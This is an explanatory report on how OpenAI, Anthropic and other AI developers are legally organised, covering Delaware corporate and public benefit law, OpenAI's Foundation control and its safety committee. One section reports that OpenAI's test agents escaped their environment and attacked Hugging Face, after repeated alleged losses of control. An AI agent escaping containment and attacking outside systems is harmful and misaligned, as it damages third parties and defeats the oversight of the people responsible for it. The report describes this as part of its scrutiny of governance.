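# How the leading AI developers are legally organised: duties, control and changes since 2015

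## Legal forms, directors' duties and control rights explained

Frontier developers are companies, or units of companies, that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Others include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. They sell similar products but have very different legal forms. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation still controls the for-profit company that now runs its business. Anthropic is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its founding document and a trust that elects most of its directors. Google DeepMind is wholly owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Some Chinese companies use a variable interest entity, an operating company that an offshore parent controls through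 contracts instead of shares.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed in writing to benefit humanity, and both have raised very large sums from investors who expect a return. Whether anyone can hold their boards to that commitment depends on corporate law, which for these two companies mostly means the law of Delaware, where both are incorporated.

### Ownership, votes and duties

When a headline reports that an investor has a 27% stake in an AI company, the percentage describes the share of the profits, or of the price in a sale, that the investor can expect. The investor's power to elect and remove directors may differ from that share. Neither the stake nor the votes determine whose interests the directors must serve.

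In a simple company with one class of shares, shareholders have the claim on profits and elect the board, and the board works for them. Delaware lets founders and investors separate these in the charter, the certificate of incorporation that fixes a company's purpose and share classes and outranks its bylaws. In the Delaware Code, section 151 (*Stock and Dividends*) permits classes of stock with full, limited or no voting power, and section 141 (*Directors and Officers*) permits a charter to give one class the right to elect particular directors. Shareholders can normally remove a director without cause by majority vote, but if one class elected the director, only that class can do so.

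A shareholder's control over a company can differ from its financial stake. Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation held 26% as of March 2026, according to a blog post on the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic (jeanne-s, 2026), but the foundation appoints and dismisses the directors. The difference is greater at Anthropic, where the trust's special class of stock pays no dividends.

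Ordinary start-ups also separate voting power from economic stake, usually in favour of investors. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid before other shareholders, and insist on board seats. Through those seats they can hire and fire managers and push for a sale. Founders can end up with very little. In a lawsuit the paper cites over the start-up NetScaler, the venture firm Sequoia had come to hold 60% of the company and the founder 3%.

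Control rights also cover changes to the charter. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* explains that the directors must propose an amendment before shareholders can vote on it. Holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must then approve it. Shareholders cannot propose an amendment themselves, but if they have the votes, they can replace directors who refuse to propose one.

### The nonprofit corporation

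A nonprofit has no owners. It can charge for what it does and build up large reserves, but it cannot pay its surplus to the people who run it, and it must use its assets for the purpose in its charter. Delaware's version is the nonstock corporation, which has members instead of stockholders. Many charities have no outside voting members, so the sitting directors choose their own successors.

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit in 2015 because it has no shareholders, according to jeanne-s. A nonprofit board can turn down money, or decline to release a product that would sell, and no investor can complain that the directors have failed him. The directors still owe duties of care and loyalty, but they owe them to the corporation and its charitable purpose.

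The people a charity exists to help are usually too many and too scattered to oversee its board, especially when the charity is meant to benefit all of humanity. American law gives this job to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate a charity and sue its directors for misusing its assets. More than one state's attorney general may have authority over the same charity. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, and both states' attorneys general negotiated conditions before its 2025 reorganisation went through.

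This is stronger outside supervision than any business corporation faces over its purpose, but it has two weaknesses. First, the attorney general decides which cases to bring and has limited staff and many other duties, while a member of the public who thinks a charity has strayed from its purpose can generally do little more than complain to the attorney general. Second, the supervision is tied to the charity and its assets, so once a business sits in a separate for-profit company, the attorney general keeps authority over the nonprofit's stake and any agreed conditions but has much less say in what the business does next.

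An attorney general therefore has the most leverage when a business is moved out of a charity. Section 363 of Delaware's corporation law bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a public benefit corporation, so a charity that wants its work to continue in that form has to transfer assets or restructure its holdings. An attorney general can then ask whether the charity got fair value for what it gave up.

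### The ordinary corporation and its subsidiaries

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation manage its business and owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. They must inform themselves before making decisions, and act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) quotes the standard applied by Delaware's courts, under which directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders and may consider other people "only instrumentally to advance that end."

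Even so, a board can in practice put safety ahead of revenue, because of the business judgment rule. *The Delaware Way*, an explainer published by the State of Delaware, calls the rule the centrepiece of the state's corporation law. If most of the directors have no personal stake in a decision, and they make it carefully and in good faith, a court will not second-guess it, even if it turns out badly. Courts find a lack of care only when directors are grossly negligent, meaning that they depart drastically from what a careful director would do. Under section 102(b)(7), a company's charter can also free directors from paying any damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

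So the board of an ordinary company could hold back an AI model for six months because an accident would ruin the company's reputation, and it would have little to fear from a shareholder's suit as long as it could connect the delay to the company's long-run value. But the board would have no duty to the public to delay. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that the words were not legally binding.

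Directors have less latitude when a company sells control of itself. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware ruling, directors of an ordinary corporation must then seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and a court will examine whether they went about it reasonably. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

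Conflicts of interest also remove the protection. Where a majority of the board has a stake in a deal, directors have traditionally had to prove that the deal was entirely fair. *The Delaware Way* describes the same review for major transactions with a controlling stockholder, even where the board has taken precautions, but amendments of March 2025 created safe harbours for such deals. The state's Supreme Court has since upheld the amendments, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21*. Approval by an independent committee or by a vote of the disinterested stockholders is now generally enough. If the controller is buying out everyone else, the deal needs both, unless the deal itself is fair. The change matters for any AI company whose founder also owns businesses that trade with it.

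Another duty has a limited bearing on AI risk. Directors must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has a system for obeying the laws that apply to it, and that managers follow it. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. To prove a breach, a plaintiff has to show something close to bad faith, meaning that the board set up no reporting system at all or knowingly ignored what the system revealed. The duty mainly concerns legal compliance. If a statute requires a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, directors who never ask about the tests could be liable, but directors who monitor the company's legal obligations probably would not be liable for taking a large but lawful risk with public safety.

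A parent company that owns all the shares of a subsidiary holds every vote, so it can replace the subsidiary's whole board whenever it likes. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988) that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must run it in the interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. A laboratory inside such a subsidiary may have its own name, charter and statement of principles, but the parent can change any of them unless it has bound itself by contract.

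### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation, or PBC, in 2013. It is a for-profit company with shares, dividends and a board. Ordinary corporation law applies except where eight sections in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter change the rules. Nevada has its own benefit-corporation statute, which xAI used for a time. PBCs were long uncommon, but Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a law firm's note on a July 2026 ruling, reports that nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs have listed their shares or are about to. They include the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade.

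Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. The definition is broad and covers positive effects, or reductions in negative ones, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders, including artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects. Each company chooses its own benefit, and the statute sets no test of how ambitious or measurable it must be. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and it would be hard to tell at any given time whether a board was failing to do that.

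The duty that sets the PBC apart is in section 365(a), which requires directors to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. The section does not weight or rank these interests. Unless the charter sets an order of priority, a board that always put its mission above profit would depart from the statute about as much as one that always put profit first.

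The statute also gives directors generous protections. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because they stand to gain from the public benefit. When a decision requires balancing, the section treats a director as having met his duties to the company and its stockholders if he informed himself, had no personal interest in the outcome, and did not make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Greco and Guarnera call this a business judgment rule in statutory form. Under section 365(c), owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director without a conflict is neither bad faith nor disloyalty for the purpose of liability shields. If a PBC's charter frees directors from damages for carelessness, a plaintiff who proved that the board had neglected the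 mission might win a court order, but would usually get no money from the directors.

Under Section 367, only stockholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue over the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or stock with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. Customers, employees without shares, campaign groups and people harmed by an AI system have no standing to enforce this duty, though they may have other claims.

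The arithmetic differs enormously between private and listed companies. Take a company worth $852 billion. While it is private, 2% of its shares is worth about $17 billion, a sum that only the largest investors, the founders or the employees as a body could muster. If it lists at the same value, $2 million of stock is enough, or roughly 0.0002% of the company. Listing cuts the entry price by a factor of about 8,500. (The 2% figure is the lower one only for listed companies worth less than $100 million, which no frontier developer is.)

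jeanne-s objects that the rule hands enforcement to exactly the people with the strongest financial reasons not to use it. For a private company that is hard to dispute. For a listed one it is much weaker, since a charity, a pension fund or a wealthy critic could buy $2 million of shares without caring much about the return. Such a buyer would still have to meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf, among them having held shares when the disputed decision was made. And a PBC that is itself a wholly owned subsidiary has just one possible plaintiff, its parent.

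A PBC must also report to its stockholders on its stated benefit at least every two years. It can give up the form by amending its charter, which until 2020 required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) reports that the 2020 amendments cut the requirement to a majority, both for leaving the form and for adopting it. Blocking an exit therefore now takes half of the shares instead of slightly more than a third, unless the charter requires a larger majority to approve it. Delaware amended its corporation law again in 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to only three sections, none in the PBC subchapter.

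### The first ruling on a PBC board's duties

For thirteen years, lawyers had to interpret section 365 almost entirely from its text. On July 29, 2026, the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. This was the first decision to address the duties of PBC directors, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students at American universities, and did not involve AI.

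Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) describes a financing dispute at MPower, which in early 2025 was about to breach a loan condition requiring it to hold $17 million in cash. Two funds that had lent MPower about $109 million, and already owned a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million of new money. In return they wanted the right to convert their old debt into shares, eventually at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Full conversion would raise their stake to about 85%. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. No shareholder vote took place, although holders of more than half the stock had asked for one and the chief executive and the company's lawyers had recommended it. Holders of roughly 30% of the stock sued.

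Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. He held that the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price could not bind PBC directors because it would contradict their duty to balance. He left open whether a court might still review a sale of control more closely than usual by asking whether the board's balancing fell within a reasonable range. He did not need to decide that question because section 365(b) protected the committee. The plaintiffs accepted that the committee's members were independent and challenged only its search for better offers, which concerned the stockholders' money. Their complaint did not address how the committee had informed itself about students or the company's stated purpose. The claim that the two funds had aided a breach also failed because, under section 365(b), there was no breach.

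The immediate benefit went to the directors, because the PBC form shielded them from stockholders who thought they had been badly diluted. Nobody in the case was trying to enforce the mission. This fits a common suspicion that the PBC form frees a board from shareholders without tying it to anything else. ABC News quotes experts who see wide leeway for companies to decide for themselves how to measure their benefit to society.

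A plaintiff who does care about the mission may have one argument available. Gibson Dunn reads the opinion as suggesting that PBC directors must inform themselves about all three interests, including the public benefit. If so, a board that never looked into the benefit before a major decision might lose the protection of section 365(b). Stockholders have a right to inspect certain company records before they sue, and the court remarked twice that these plaintiffs had not used it. Board minutes with no reference to the mission would be stronger initial evidence than anything the MPower investors had. How far this reasoning extends is uncertain, because the ruling came at the earliest stage of a lawsuit and rested partly on what the plaintiffs conceded, and Delaware's courts may later rule differently.

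### Shares with extra votes

Founders who want to keep control while selling most of the economic value usually use dual-class shares, in which one class carries more votes per share than another. The default in Delaware is one vote per share, but section 212 of the Delaware Code lets a charter set a different number. The number can also depend on who holds the stock. At the dating-app company Bumble, shares held by the founder or the investment firm Blackstone have ten votes each, and all other shares have one. A stockholder challenged the arrangement, and Vice Chancellor Laster upheld it in 2023.

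The effect is easy to calculate. Let *f* be the fraction of all shares that carry *k* votes each, while the rest carry one. The high-vote shares supply *kf* votes for every 1 − *f* votes from the others, so their part of the total is

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

Founders who hold 12% of the shares, with ten votes each, have 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.88), or about 58%, of the votes. They bear 12% of any loss but can win any ordinary vote. With *k* votes a share, a majority requires a fraction of the stock greater than *f* = 1/(*k* + 1), which for ten votes a share is one-eleventh, or about 9.1%. The founders would lose their majority if the company issued enough new ordinary shares to reduce their 12% to 9%, which would give them 49.7% of the votes.

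Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors and, unless the charter reserves seats for another class, elect the whole board. Their majority also counts under the PBC rules, because section 212 treats references to a majority of shares as references to a majority of votes when shares carry unequal votes. In a PBC whose charter has no special safeguards, founders with 12% of the stock and ten votes a share could therefore approve abandoning PBC status without any other shareholder's vote, once a board they had elected proposed it.

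## OpenAI: a company controlled by a nonprofit foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT, and appoints all of its directors. It does so through a special class of stock, not through extra votes per share. This arrangement dates from October 2025. Until then the same nonprofit, under the name OpenAI, Inc., managed the business directly. For about four months from December 2024, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control.

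### A charity takes on investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. Its charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The charter also rules out "the private gain of any person," as *An Open Letter* quoted it in April 2025. The letter came from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers, former OpenAI employees and others who opposed the company's restructuring. The nonprofit also came under California's supervision because it worked there. It registered with the state's charities registry from an address in Mountain View (OpenAI, 2017).

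Donations could not pay for training ever larger models, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. As jeanne-s explains, investors could receive up to $100 for each dollar they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit controlled the for-profit subsidiary through a chain of companies. It wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the subsidiary. Microsoft, other investors and employees held stakes in the business but could not vote on the nonprofit's directors. Delaware lets the members of a limited liability company rewrite its managers' duties by contract, and OpenAI's operating agreement rewrote them to favour the mission. Not For Private Gain later described the result as comprehensive management control, meaning that the nonprofit's board could settle any question about the business without going through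 a second board. Press reports in 2023 put the nonprofit's financial stake at only about 2%, on top of its claim to profits above the caps.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but they gave almost no detail. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, and investors had no vote. Reuters reported that some investors were considering a lawsuit, but they had few grounds to sue because the directors did not owe them a return.

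The board came under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, and the company could not do without either. Microsoft, which supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. After five days the board took him back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, while the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, is still a director. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

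jeanne-s takes the episode as evidence that the nonprofit would struggle to enforce any decision that seriously hurt investors. It is a single case, and an odd one, because the directors were removing a popular chief executive without explaining why. Employees might react differently to a board that held back one dangerous model and published its reasons. Still, no charter can make employees stay, and theirs have a great deal riding on the share price. By jeanne-s's count they own about 25% of the company.

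### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would run its business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept an ordinary shareholder's rights and a minority stake, which press reports in January 2025 valued at about $30 billion. OpenAI needed more capital than its existing form could easily attract. It had announced $6.6 billion of new funding in late 2024 (Fortune, 2026). jeanne-s reports that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, threatened to cut a $30 billion investment to $20 billion unless OpenAI removed its profit caps.

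The plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company. Rob Bonta of California investigated for about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In its April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain urged both to stop the plan, arguing that control over how AGI is developed was so central to the charity's purpose that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public. If that argument is right, paying the nonprofit a fair price for its stake would not have prevented the breach.

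OpenAI changed course in May 2025. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control of the whole enterprise and take a significant shareholding in the new PBC. The letter mentioned consultation with civic leaders and both attorneys general, but the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

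Not For Private Gain still objected that a shareholder that picks the board has less power than a manager that makes the decisions. An attorney general who supervises the charity can oversee only what the charity controls, so any power the nonprofit lost would also be removed from public supervision. The states spent the next five months negotiating conditions that partly answer this objection.

### What the Foundation owns

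The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. OpenAI, Inc. became the OpenAI Foundation, and the limited liability company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put Microsoft's stake at $135 billion. All of these shares now rise and fall in value together, without any cap. Microsoft also has contractual rights to OpenAI's technology, which the next section covers.

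The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive further shares later. It will receive shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price exceeds that mark, the more shares it will get. The closing figures imply that the company is worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would mean a value of at least $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation could receive.

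Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for fast growth, and that this could sway its judgment about releasing a model. The concern is reasonable, but the warrant only adds to an existing incentive, since the foundation's ordinary stake of $130 billion already gives it plenty of reason to want the company to grow.

### How it controls the company

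The Foundation's power over the board does not depend on its 26%. It holds the company's Class N common stock, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out what comes with it. As long as the Foundation keeps this stock, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to

- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
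- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions for Class B stock, create other shares that vote on directors;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

The California memorandum and Delaware's announcement say that the Foundation has the sole power to appoint directors, but they do not describe its power to remove them as "sole". Article V of the company's charter, which Not For Private Gain cites in its November 2025 statement, also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Foundation has the sole power both to appoint and to remove directors.

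That vote would be hard to win against the Foundation's wishes. If each share carries one vote, the Foundation holds 26% of the votes, and its opponents would need about 90% of the rest to reach two-thirds. They could not do it without Microsoft, because the remaining shareholders together hold only 47%. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, opponents would need about 83% of the rest.

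The Foundation would then fill the empty seats, so shareholders can remove directors but not choose their replacements. Even so, Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could vote out directors who seem too attached to the mission. A director who wanted to stay would have some reason to keep Microsoft satisfied.

The greater weakness may be that the Foundation can give up its control. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's own board decides whether to relinquish the Class N stock. The directors would have to justify doing so under their duty to the charity, but they would not need anyone else's agreement.

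### The mission in safety decisions

OpenAI's charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues". They may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. On other matters, they have the usual duty of directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the mission with those interests.

Suppose the company has a model ready for sale, some of its safety staff have doubts, and a three-month delay would cost a billion dollars in revenue. An ordinary PBC board could weigh the lost revenue against the risk, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count it as a loss to shareholders. They could perhaps argue that the revenue would pay for research that serves the mission. The rule's wording does not clearly exclude that argument, so the rule is probably less strict in practice than it looks.

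The rule also depends on what counts as safety or security. The memorandum includes everything the members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decide in that role, but gives no general definition. The rule plainly covers the release of a powerful model, but might not cover lobbying against a safety law. In 2025, Not For Private Gain regretted that the states had not extended the rule to such lobbying. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI has not published its interpretation. The coalition asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

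The committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body, and the nonprofit's board gave it more authority that September. It now belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety practices for developing and deploying models across the enterprise. It can require changes to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 resolution that lists the committee's powers.

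Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives the information the company's directors regularly get.

Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the Foundation's control has affected the business. It also counts against the claim in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) that the leading AI companies ultimately resolve every tension in favour of financial interest. But the testimony does not show how much the delays cost, which models they affected or what the committee had found. If the delays were short and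 affected only minor releases, they would be weak evidence that the committee could stop a major one.

### What OpenAI owes the attorneys general

Under the California memorandum, the Foundation must give the state's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the mission in the company's charter;
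- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's announcement refers more generally to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. California must also receive advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority.

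Notice gives a state time to act but does not give it a veto. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or sue, claiming either that OpenAI had breached the memorandum or that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty to the charity. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent, and California's courts would hear disputes over it.

Other terms give the states regular access. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to California's officials twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, while Delaware's PBC statute requires only a report to stockholders every two years. The company had not published its first progress report when Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September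 2026.

The coalition considers the settlement much better than the December 2024 plan but much worse than the 2019 structure. Attorneys general have lost influence over ordinary commercial decisions because the nonprofit no longer makes them. But they now have specific promises to enforce and meetings where they can ask questions, and they had little occasion to do either before 2024.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

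After the recapitalization, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said it did this to avoid "fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success would advance together.

The overlap between the two boards has some justification, since directors who sit on both know the business and two hostile boards could paralyse the company. But it also means that nearly all the people who can dismiss the company's directors are company directors themselves. They must serve only the mission when acting for the Foundation, but must also weigh shareholders' interests when acting for the company, except on safety and security. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on when each duty applies.

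Not For Private Gain says that if the shared directors came to think mainly as company directors, the Foundation's rights would chiefly protect them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cites a *Financial Times* report of February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. Such rights are useful to directors who want to keep their seats, whatever their view of the mission.

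Both states required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who does not sit on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board. Christiano used to work at OpenAI and researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP being the nonprofit), which could mean that someone already on the board in 2025 had to leave the company's board. Delaware's version requires only two Foundation directors who are not on both boards, and even OpenAI's critics accept that Christiano's appointment satisfied the requirement.

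Christiano also joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He called his decision to join "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge developers by results they could verify. His appointment gives the committee more expertise and probably makes it more willing to object. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still also sit on the company's board, so Kolter and Christiano would need the support of at least four of them to win a vote of the full Foundation board.

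### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's September report describes the decisions that came before the attack. On June 27 OpenAI staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations on July 7. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, which lasted a weekend, and OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its models were responsible.

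Whether to keep running such tests is surely a safety and security decision, so the mission-only rule applied and the committee had authority to intervene. But its best-known power, to halt a release, was no help while the models were still in testing. Its wider authority over model development would have helped only if somebody had told it about the problem, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anybody did.

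Little is publicly known about what the committee did afterwards. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation, and Not For Private Gain's report describes no other action by the committee after the break-in. The company itself paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and by November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It had restarted its largest training run on August 28. To judge the Foundation's control, an outsider would need to know whether the committee ordered the pause, approved the restart or merely heard about them.

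The committee may also lack the means to do much more. Its members are part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to work on its grants. The Foundation had no chief executive either. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing how OpenAI is governed, but his words fit the coalition's impression that the Foundation leaves safety to the company it is supposed to supervise.

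In November 2026 California's Attorney General sued over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation and the company as defendants and alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the state has not received the information it wanted through the regular meetings in the memorandum.

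Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which the state could use against a developer with any legal form. The complaint also quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in the statement Christiano made on joining the board of the Foundation, which is a defendant in the suit.

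### The critics' report card and OpenAI's answers

A year after the settlement, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which grades the company on its obligations under the California memorandum and the law. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." The critics never thought it realistic to expect people who sit on both boards to put the mission ahead of profit.

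Their most specific evidence concerns directors' other investments. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held personal stakes. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI, and Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. According to the report card, the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings.

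These holdings do not show that any contract was unfair. Delaware's courts have traditionally required proof of fairness when a majority of directors have a conflict of interest, and Altman and D'Angelo were only two of the company's seven directors when OpenAI signed with Cerebras. The holdings are a bigger problem for the promise that most of the company's directors will be independent. Under the memorandum, employees and managers do not count as independent, but the company's board otherwise decides which outside interests could compromise a director's judgment. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain rates the promise as potentially broken, though it concedes that Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI and that the promise is kept on a narrow reading.

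The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and of dissolving four safety teams just before the break-in, including the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor quoted in Fortune, likewise sees the change to the mission statement as a choice of profit over safety.

This charge is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns the wording OpenAI uses to summarise its mission. The memorandum sets the mission as the one in the nonprofit's charter at the time, and Delaware's announcement describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, rates OpenAI as compliant on this point. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes the *Financial Times* story that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July,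 and says the team remains.

OpenAI responds more broadly, in its account of its structure, that the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time and that the arrangement has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today." The Foundation's powers are real, and Christiano's appointment and the two delays to models are evidence that they are sometimes used. The critics have a stronger case about the people who hold those powers. On present evidence, the Foundation can slow a release when its committee asks. The one board that tried something comparable to overruling the company on a matter that threatened its value gave way within a week, and whether the Foundation's board would do so is unknown.

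### What the Musk verdict left open

Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. The settlement with the attorneys general did not satisfy him. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, who called the settlement "a hastily arranged deal" that could not sanitise unlawful conduct.

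The case went to trial before a federal jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports. Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise to their donors or misused charitable assets. It also did not establish that the 2025 recapitalization was lawful or that the nonprofit received fair value.

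It did not bind the attorneys general either, because they were not parties to the case. The California memorandum also reserves each side's rights in other litigation. In practice, OpenAI no longer faces the one lawsuit that might have unwound its structure. The case also gave the public sworn testimony about how the Foundation works, which OpenAI had not volunteered.

### Plans to sell shares to the public

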